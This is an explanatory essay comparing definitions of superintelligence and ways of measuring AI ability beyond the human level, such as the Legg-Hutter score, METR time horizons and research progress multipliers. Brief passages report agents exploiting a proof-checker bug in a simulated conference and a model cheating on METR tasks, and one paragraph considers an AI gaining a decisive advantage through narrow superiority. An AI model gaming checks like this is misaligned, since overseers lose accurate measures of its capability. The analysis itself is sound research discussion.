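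For a law or contract, the fixed date seems better because the threshold would otherwise move during a dispute. The moving baseline is more useful to a government worried about cyberattacks, which needs to know whether today's defenders can keep up using today's tools. The older definitions leave this choice to the reader. Good's, for example, does not say whether the person compared with the machine can use a computer.

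Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which doesn't need a date. Under it, a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. For example, an AI that scores 80 on a very broad test by itself and 95 with the help of 10,000 people would not be a superintelligence, because the people still contribute a lot. An AI that goes from 99 to 99.1 with their help would be.

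They rejected it for two reasons. First, it sets the bar higher, possibly much higher, because people who use AI might keep adding something useful long after the AI alone had overtaken every human organisation. It would be strange not to call such a system superintelligent just because it still benefited from some advice. Second, the definition encourages the common mistake of thinking that such an AI would make humans obsolete. Even if people could add no cognitive work, somebody would still have to use the AI to produce things that people find worthwhile.

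The first reason is stronger, at least if the aim is to describe ordinary usage. The second is more an objection to the name than to the definition. But the rejected definition has the practical advantage that a lab could partly test it. The lab could give its AI the same project twice, once alone and once with its best staff, and compare the results, whereas it could not give the project to an imaginary group of experts from 2010.

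### The Legg-Hutter score

A measure of intelligence that didn't refer to humans would avoid the moving target. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the DeepMind report, proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game of chess. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward.

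The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

where:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
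- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity cuts the weight in half.

For example, if there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 10 and 20 bits, their weights would be 1/8, 1/1,024 and about one in a million. A specialist that earned a reward of 0.9 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.0000009. A generalist that earned 0.5 in the simplest, 0.3 in the next and nothing in the most complex would score about 0.063, more than 70,000 times as much.

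Legg and Hutter made the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. It was superb in one fairly complex environment but useless everywhere else, so it would score very low. A simple program that kept a table of which actions had worked well in the past would score higher.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58. They wanted their measure to favour agents that would say 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's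 razor as a basis for the weights.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that these weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A superintelligence that differed from an ordinary person mainly in very complicated environments, such as managing a whole research field, could therefore get nearly the same score. Simple environments can still be difficult, though. The rules of Go are short, yet a strong player will beat a weak one almost every time.

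No computer can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. To be sure of having found that program, someone would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. The score can still be estimated, as Legg and Veness (2011) did in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by testing agents on a sample of programs.

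A more serious problem is that the score depends on the programming language used to measure complexity (strictly, on the "universal Turing machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs). Changing the language changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is some programming language in which that strategy scores almost as high as possible. They chose a language in which the shortest programs describe environments that reward that strategy and punish all others. They also showed that AIXI, the theoretical agent designed to get the maximum score, can score close to the minimum if the test uses a different language from the one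 built into the agent. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

The languages in these proofs are very contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. An earlier attempt looked for the languages that others could most easily simulate, but it turned out to have no solution.

The score is still useful in a fairly modest way. Once someone has fixed a language, it makes precise the idea that intelligence is a matter of degree, explains why narrow systems rank low, and has an upper limit that real systems can approach but not reach. Genewein and colleagues use it only in this loose way. It can't set a threshold for superintelligence, because nobody knows what a human would score or how much higher a superintelligence should score.

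*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) offers another alternative to comparing AI with humans, which is to measure how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including tasks that humans cannot do. The paper argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities that evolved under particular pressures, so there is no reason to expect the most capable AI to have the same profile. The measure seems a good way to track progress, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important and how fast is fast enough.

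### Three hard cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same systems. One real and two imaginary ones bring out the main differences:

- AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far better than people at one task and cannot do most others.
- An all-round expert equals the best human specialists in every field but doesn't surpass them in any.
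- A super-individual is much better than every single person at everything, but a large company can still outperform it on big projects.

| Definition | AlphaFold | All-round expert | Super-individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014 ("exceeds humans") | No | Yes, if "humans" means typical people | Yes |
| Chalmers, AI+ | No | Probably | Yes |
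| Chalmers, AI++ | No | No | Probably not |
| AI Futures Project | No | No | Yes, if its lead is twice the gap between best and median |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | No | No | Depends on the size of the expert groups |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Human obsolescence | No | No | No |

The Legg-Hutter score is missing because it has no threshold. AlphaFold would score very low on it, for the same reason as Deep Blue, and the other two would score higher by an unknown amount.

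All the definitions exclude AlphaFold, but the all-round expert is harder to classify. It matches the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law without surpassing them, so Good's definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition would exclude it. However, no human has ever matched the best specialists in every field, so this system would probably rank above every individual on any single scale of intelligence that accounts for breadth, which is all that AI+ requires.

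Genewein and colleagues accept that a system like this would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and ASI. The AI Futures Project calls it "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A separate name seems better, because "AGI" suggests the abilities of an ordinary colleague and "superintelligence" suggests that the system can do things no expert can.

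The definitions differ most on the super-individual. It easily meets Good's and Bostrom's definitions, which compare machines with individual people. It fails DeepMind's test because a company can outperform it. It also fails the human obsolescence test. If a company does better than the AI alone, the two together should do at least as well as the company, so adding people improves the result. Whether it meets the AI Futures definition depends on how far it surpasses the best human. A system 64 times as good as the best programmer might pass and still lose to a firm with 50,000 employees.

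Two people could therefore agree on everything a lab's AI can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence, because one requires it to outclass any person and the other requires it to outclass any institution. A system that outclassed any person would already change what it means to hire an expert, while one that outclassed any institution could make it hard for companies and governments to compete with whoever controlled it.

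A system could be dangerous without meeting any of these definitions. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being strongly superior to humans in only one or two respects. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated much larger populations with relatively small advantages in technology and strategy. Disease and local allies also helped the Spanish a great deal, which weakens the example, but the general point doesn't depend on it. An AI that was far better than any organisation at breaking into computers, but mediocre at everything else, would meet none of the definitions in the table.

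## Tests of general ability beyond the human level

Even after a lab defines superintelligence, it needs a way to tell whether its model meets the definition. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Almost every benchmark depends on people who can do the tasks, because somebody has to work out the right answers or judge the responses. This works while the model is worse than those people, but a superintelligence is by definition better than them.

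### Why benchmarks stop at the human level

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 40 of the answers wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 96 percent, and further learning cannot raise its score. A model whose answers all match the experts', including the mistakes, scores 100 percent. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, then found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors. They could fix the answer key because they could still follow the model's corrections.

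Comparing a model directly with an organisation removes the need for an answer key but costs far too much. A decade of work by 30,000 experts, the kind of group in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, would cost $60 billion at $200,000 a year each, and would give the lab a result for only one task. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a benchmark is impractical. They think people might not recognise a superintelligence even if they had one, especially if they used it only for mundane tasks.

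The difficulty of measuring general ability beyond the human level has been called the Evaluation Problem. Developers improve an AI by making changes and keeping those that raise some score. To continue past the human level, they need a score that covers general ability, gives frequent feedback and doesn't depend on people who can no longer judge the work, and nobody has one. Without such a score, superintelligence is hard to recognise, and it might also arrive later, since a lab that can't tell good changes from bad ones will make slower progress.

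Models under strong pressure to raise a score also find flaws in the test that they can exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread through the group. Anyone looking only at the number of accepted proofs would have mistaken this for a sudden leap in mathematical ability. Some agents reported the cheating to the organisers and staged a boycott, so AI referees may be part of a solution.

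### Measuring without a human answer key

Genewein and colleagues suggest several replacements for human answers. One is to have AIs compete with each other, as chess programs do. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Ratings have no maximum, because a new program can overtake the old champion by beating it.

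A rating, however, measures skill at only one game and against only the opponents in the pool. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any professional, but in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat it in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that another program had found and that KataGo's rating did not reflect. Most useful work also isn't a zero-sum contest, and Genewein and colleagues leave open what a test of cooperation beyond the human level would look like.

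An AI could also write the test. One system sets tasks, others try to solve them, and the developers keep the tasks that best separate the solvers. Among ten solvers, a task that five solve separates 25 of the 45 pairs, a task that nine solve separates nine, and a task that all ten solve separates none. This method can produce harder tasks as long as the setter can invent them. It works best when a task is easier to set than to solve. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is much harder.

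Few real tasks have a hidden answer that the system setting them can compare with the solver's. A problem in business strategy, for example, has none. The tasks that separate AIs most sharply might also involve some trivial skill that one of them lacks. Current models also seem poor at writing tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on new evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In one of them, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

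Compression is a more abstract test. A program that predicts data well can store it in less space, because a symbol to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. A model that always gives the correct symbol a probability of 50 percent needs a million bits for a million symbols, and one that gives it 90 percent needs about 152,000. The predictions are checked against the data themselves, so nobody has to know the solution in advance.

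Genewein and colleagues doubt that predicting human-made data will distinguish one superhuman AI from another. They point to SuperARC, a test that generates its own puzzles at different levels of complexity. But nobody can calculate the best possible compression in general, for the same reason that nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score, so we can't tell from a good result how much better a system could do. A system could also predict very well but be bad at planning or negotiating.

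The last replacement is economic output. An AI that raises a company's productivity must be handling real work, including tasks that no test designer thought of. But measured output depends on prices as well as ability. If lawyers sell 100 contracts at $100 each, and AI then lets them sell 200 at $10, their revenue falls from $10,000 to $2,000 although they produce twice as much. Statisticians can correct for price changes, though this is harder when quality changes too. Output also arrives late, and a model that a lab keeps for its own research may add nothing to measured output for years. High output could come from one brilliant system or from a million mediocre copies, so this measure works better for a whole fleet than for a single model.

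### Deriving general relativity

Some people have proposed a single feat as a decisive test. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. He said that AI in 2025 clearly could not. Genewein and colleagues discuss this as a possible test for superintelligence.

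Genewein and colleagues explain its appeal using the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in new ways, exploring an existing set of ideas, and creating a new way of thinking. They place AI's theorem proofs and AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised professional Go players in 2016, mostly in the first two groups. General relativity belongs in the third, because Einstein replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time.

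A lab could run the test by training a model only on text from before general relativity existed. Judges could check the model's equations against the orbit of Mercury, which shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. This discrepancy would be a fair clue because astronomers knew about it before Einstein explained it.

The experiment would be hard to interpret whether the model succeeded or failed. Far less text survives from before 1910 than modern models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little training data. A success would be suspect if the training data included a modern footnote, or if the researchers, who know the answer, had steered the model towards it. If the model produced 10,000 theories and only one was correct, the judges would have to pick it out, which was much of the work Einstein did.

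Even a clean success would only match what one person achieved in about eight years of work. That would be astonishing, but by itself it wouldn't show that the AI surpassed the best humans, let alone large organisations, and it wouldn't test the AI's ability to write a novel or run a hospital. The test seems better suited to the narrower question of whether AI can form new concepts at all. Genewein and colleagues call the possibility that it can't the "abstraction barrier". They think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. That is probably true, but no person alive in 1650 could have done it either.

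A lab could instead use a problem that is still unsolved, such as uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics. Because no one knows the answer, it couldn't be in the training data, but the judges might need new experiments to find out whether the AI was right.

### Running a country, a company or a laboratory

On the Big Technology Podcast in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered "a candidate definition for superintelligence". A system would qualify if it could do a better job as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large lab than any person could, even a person working "with the assistance of AI". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the passage.

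Altman has not always used the same standard for superintelligence. Fortune (2025) quotes him telling the German newspaper Die Welt a few months earlier that scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence. Angelo (2026) reports that in February 2026 he said superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" be a better chief executive of a major company than any human executive. This prediction leaves open whether superintelligence could do the job that well from the start.

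The clause about assistance makes the podcast version much harder to satisfy, but it doesn't specify which AI the person may use. Beating a president who has last year's chatbot might be fairly easy. If the president has the same AI that is being tested, strictly beating the pair is impossible in the ideal case, because the president could follow all the AI's advice and do equally well. A workable version would require that the person add nothing to the AI's performance. That is close to the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected, which covers a large group of people across all tasks rather than one person in a few jobs.

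Chess shows how large the gap can be between a machine that is better than any person and one that is better than any person using AI. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines, and several grandmasters entered with strong computers. Two American amateurs won it using three ordinary computers. Their main skill was managing the programs, including knowing when to doubt them.

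Human-computer teams could still outplay computers alone for some years after that. Then the programs became so strong that a human partner rarely improved on their moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers, almost every game now ends in a draw. So people kept contributing for well over a decade after a computer first beat the world champion. That period might be shorter in other fields, because AI now improves faster than chess programs did. It might also be longer, because work such as a president's, unlike chess, includes deciding what counts as winning.

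Leadership is also very noisy to measure. Suppose companies' annual returns vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and an AI chief executive adds 3 points a year, a large gain. A trial would need about 800 company-years under AI and another 800 under people for that lead to be twice its standard error. Even then, it would only show that the AI was better than the average executive, whereas Altman's test requires it to be better than any. Leading a country would be harder still to test, because there are few countries and nobody can repeat a presidency with a different leader. Running a laboratory is the most practical of his examples, because a company could give an AI and a human research director the same budget and compare their discoveries.

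### Proofs, code and robots in 2026

In 2026 AI produced results that no person had managed. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science had assumed. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years.

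Genewein and colleagues also list impressive feats in software. AI translated Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux.

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 calculations in TheoPhysEval right at an average cost of under $3, while a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. Experts had already solved the problems, so the score shows that the model can do expert-level work faster and more cheaply than any human could. It can't show that the model is better at physics than the experts, except in the few cases where the model corrected them.

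Results in other areas were much weaker. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written software changes by whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent, in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

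Hong's result is the most relevant to generality because it measures the models against what an employer would accept from a person. Maintainers also reject many changes written by people, so 49.1 percent doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is a worse programmer than those people. The robot result is weak evidence about mental ability if the failures were mainly problems of balance and timing. Still, it would be hard to call a system with these scores superhuman across virtually all tasks.

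Part of the explanation is that answers in mathematics and much of programming are easy to check. Developers can train a model by letting it try a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that pass. When they use the model, they can again generate many attempts and keep one that passes. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, 5,000 independent attempts give it a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker will identify it. Someone who asked the same model for 5,000 plans to reform a hospital might get five excellent ones, but would have no quick way of finding them.

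A famous proof shows that an AI system can go beyond existing human knowledge, which some people used to doubt. It doesn't show how reliably the system can do this, because announcements rarely mention the problems it failed to solve. It also doesn't show that the ability extends to work where mistakes take months to appear. The results above come from several models, some unreleased, and combining the best score from each would describe a system that no lab is known to have.

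### Task time horizons

A time horizon measures ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50 percent horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A simple form of the curve is

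chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of 10-hour tasks, 50 percent of 40-hour tasks and 20 percent of 160-hour tasks. The hours refer to people. The model itself might finish a 40-hour task in one hour or in sixty.

The measure has become very influential. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling the measure the best benchmark available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs". Horizons have also risen faster than some specialists expected. In January, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Faisal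 (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. It would reach 300,000 working years, the effort in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, in a little over seven years. The measure becomes odd at this scale, because no person could complete such a task and a team's time depends on how well it divides the work.

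Measurements become unreliable long before that. Fitting a curve to a model's results requires failures as well as successes, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

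METR's November update added longer tasks, but people need a long time to do them. If METR hired three people for each of 20 year-long tasks, it would need 60 person-years of work, costing $12 million at $200,000 per person-year, and the horizon would have grown tenfold by the time they finished. Estimating how long people would take is faster but less reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different assumptions about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon measured at 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

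A separate test had the same problem. *Think Fast* is a set of tasks that models have to solve without writing out their reasoning, and its creators had predicted that time horizons on it could pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes already, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set.

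Doubling the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. If that is right, a steepening curve doesn't prove that ability itself is accelerating.

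A deeper limitation of the horizon is that it can't separate systems beyond the level of human experts. An AI that could do everything the best professionals can would succeed at tasks of any length that people can complete, so it would have no finite horizon, and neither would a superintelligence. The measure might still give a good warning that AI is approaching the expert level, but it is weakest on the kinds of tasks that current models do worst. Newsroom America reported that in one of METR's new tests of judgment, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

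### A scale with numeric thresholds

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* tries to replace vague descriptions with numbers. Its levels run from AAI-0 (fixed office automation) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence), which requires an AI to beat groups of experts. An assessor scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and economic throughput, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine qualities and 0.1 on the tenth gets 0.79 overall.

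The best part of the scale is its method for measuring self-improvement. An assessor tests a system before and after it revises itself, and tests an unchanged copy at the same two points. If the revised system's score rises from 0.60 to 0.68 while the copy's rises from 0.60 to 0.63, the assessor credits the revision with only 0.05, because the other 0.03 probably came from something else, such as an easier set of questions. A lab could use this method even if it rejected the rest of the scale.

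The other numbers are less objective than they look. To turn a raw result r into a score, the assessor chooses a lower anchor L and an upper anchor U and calculates (r − L)/(U − L), setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A raw result of 60 becomes 0.2 with anchors of 50 and 100, but 0.75 with anchors of 0 and 80. The paper suggests the performance of an expert team as one possible upper anchor. Then a system that equals the team and one that is a hundred times better both score 1, so the index, like an ordinary benchmark, can't measure performance above the human level. Only the separate, expensive comparison with expert groups at the top level could distinguish the two systems.

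Some of the formulas could also produce perverse results. The raw autonomy score depends on how many actions a system takes without interruption, up to a maximum. If the maximum is 100, a system that finishes a job in 20 actions gets 0.2, and a less efficient one that takes 100 actions gets 1.

The scale's self-improvement coefficient measures how much capability a system gains per unit of resources that it decides to use. AAI-5 requires improvement to keep accelerating, but capability is scored between 0 and 1, so gains have to shrink as a system nears the top unless assessors keep adding harder tasks. The paper proves that an AAI-3 system will eventually reach AAI-5 if it improves fast enough, but the proof depends on the scale's assumptions and doesn't show that any real system satisfies them. Its experiments use synthetic data, so they illustrate the calculations without testing whether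 the thresholds are sensible.

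## Research acceleration as a marker: from automated coding to superintelligence

A lab could track the pace of its own research instead of testing its models directly. If the lab were going through Good's intelligence explosion, its research should speed up, even if nobody there could still grade the models' answers. The best-known attempt to quantify this is the forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote to accompany *AI 2027*. It sets out four milestones, from automated coding to superintelligence, and estimates how fast research would go at each.

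### The research progress multiplier

The research progress multiplier is how many times faster a lab's AI software improves with AI help than it would without. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the same lab. One uses AI as usual, and the other cannot use AI from after 2024 to speed up its research. If the second version needs N weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N.

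Software here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into ability. Both versions of the lab have essentially the same hardware, so a lab can't raise its multiplier by buying chips. Because the multiplier covers only software, it overstates how much faster AI as a whole would improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute. If software improved 25 times as fast and training compute kept growing at its current pace, AI would improve about 13 times as fast overall (0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 1).

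The imaginary lab without AI help can still study models in its experiments and train on model-generated text, but it can't use AI to think up, write or run the experiments. It has the workforce that a leading lab would have had if hiring had followed earlier trends. Without that rule, a real lab could raise its multiplier by firing half its researchers, because the imaginary lab would lose them too and slow down.

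Any figure for the multiplier is an estimate, since the second lab doesn't exist. Even simpler comparisons have become difficult. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, the host mentions that METR can no longer properly measure how much AI speeds up programmers, because programmers don't want to work without it.

The multiplier also describes speed at a single moment. Lifland's extreme example on the podcast is an AI with a multiplier of a million in a lab that has almost reached the limits of what algorithms can do. The AI would still make very little progress, and the lab's human staff would make a millionth of that. So a lab with a steady multiplier of 10 will not keep improving ten times as fast as it used to, because the easy discoveries run out. *AI 2027*'s forecast of when coding would be automated did not account for this. According to the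 AI Futures Project, fixing the mistake and lowering the estimated help from weaker AIs made the predicted date about two years later.

### Four milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding for AI research, as well as the lab's best coder and 30 times as fast | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the lab's best researcher and 30 times as fast | 25 |
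| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with a lead over the best researcher twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the median | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, with the same kind of lead over the best professional | 2,000 |

To reach the first milestone, a lab must be able to use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the lab's top coder needs. A lab with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents. If the work divided perfectly, they would write as much code as 900,000 programmers who were each as fast as the top coder. The limit on compute matters because a lab that had to stop its experiments to run the agents would gain much less from them.

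A superhuman AI researcher is no cleverer than the best person in the lab. Its multiplier of 25 comes from running many copies at high speed, each as good as the best human. A lab that observed such a multiplier would learn something about its copies as a group, but it could not conclude that any one copy surpassed human experts, or that the AI was any good at law or medicine.

To get from research speed to superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland must also assume that an AI extremely skilled at AI research will soon be able to acquire most other skills. They guess that the last step, to superintelligence, is about one and a half times as large as the step before it. Someone who expects skills to transfer poorly should treat a high research-speed multiplier as a sign of what Hendrycks and colleagues call Recursive AI, and look for separate evidence of superintelligence.

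### Why coding 100 times as fast makes research only five times as fast

AI researchers choose an experiment, write the code, run it on the lab's chips, interpret the result and choose the next experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would speed up coding about 100-fold, taking their speed, numbers and skill together. The other steps would change much less. An experiment that takes three days on the available chips would still take that long, and people would still have to work out what the result means.

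Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster the part becomes. If coding took half of the time and became 100 times as fast, research would go 1/(0.5 + 0.005) = 1.98 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double its speed. To get a fivefold gain this way, coding would have to take up about 81 percent of the time to begin with.

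Kokotajlo and Lifland get their fivefold gain differently, by asking what a lab would change if code cost almost nothing:

- It could give most of its chips to its most important project. Today those chips would sit idle while the team wrote code, so labs spread them across many projects. Estimated gain: 1.5 to 3 times.
- It could redesign experiments to use less compute (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could waste less, because agents would catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
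- It could run more elaborate experiments that test several things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- It would lose something because copies of one model share the same blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

Multiplying these ranges gives about 5.8, with a 90 percent interval of 3.4 to 10. They settled on 5 and describe it as a guess.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Amdahl's law limits how quickly a lab completes each research cycle, but that progress also depends on how much the lab learns from each one. People who doubt that research can speed up much further often rely on the law. They argue that if gathering data from humans takes 10 percent of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it, research can never go more than ten times as fast. To see the effect of learning more per cycle, suppose a cycle takes ten days, five for running the experiment and five for everything else. An AI that did everything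 else instantly would double the speed. If it also chose experiments that taught the lab three times as much, research would go six times as fast, even though each experiment still took five days.

The reply works if researchers could be choosing much better experiments. Research taste is the skill of choosing the right experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. If the best human researchers already choose about as well as possible, Amdahl's law should apply fairly strictly. Whether it does could make a large difference to the speed-up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cautiously assumes that AI never automates the last bit of AI research. If humans kept a part that used to take 1 percent of the time, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 100, well below the multipliers for the last two milestones.

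### Where 25, 250 and 2,000 come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. First they listed separate gains and multiplied them, as they had for the coder, and got 417, which they considered too high. They acknowledged that this also casts doubt on their figure for the coder, since the same method produced it.

The second method starts from a lab where everyone works 30 times as fast. The chips don't speed up, so each person has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. Based on small informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers with a tenth of their compute would progress at 40 percent of their usual speed. They extrapolate this to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute, which makes overall progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). (Their formula, 0.4 to the power of log₁₀ 30, gives 26 percent, which would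 make progress nearly 8 times as fast.) They multiply by 3 because there are also 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because all of them are as good as the best. Then they roughly halve the result because the copies are so alike, which gives 26.

For the third method, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an existing survey in which five current or former employees of frontier labs imagined that their company had 30 copies of each person, working 30 times as fast. The employees' estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a typical value of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all AI progress, not only software, and again multiplied by 2.5 for quality, which gives about 24.

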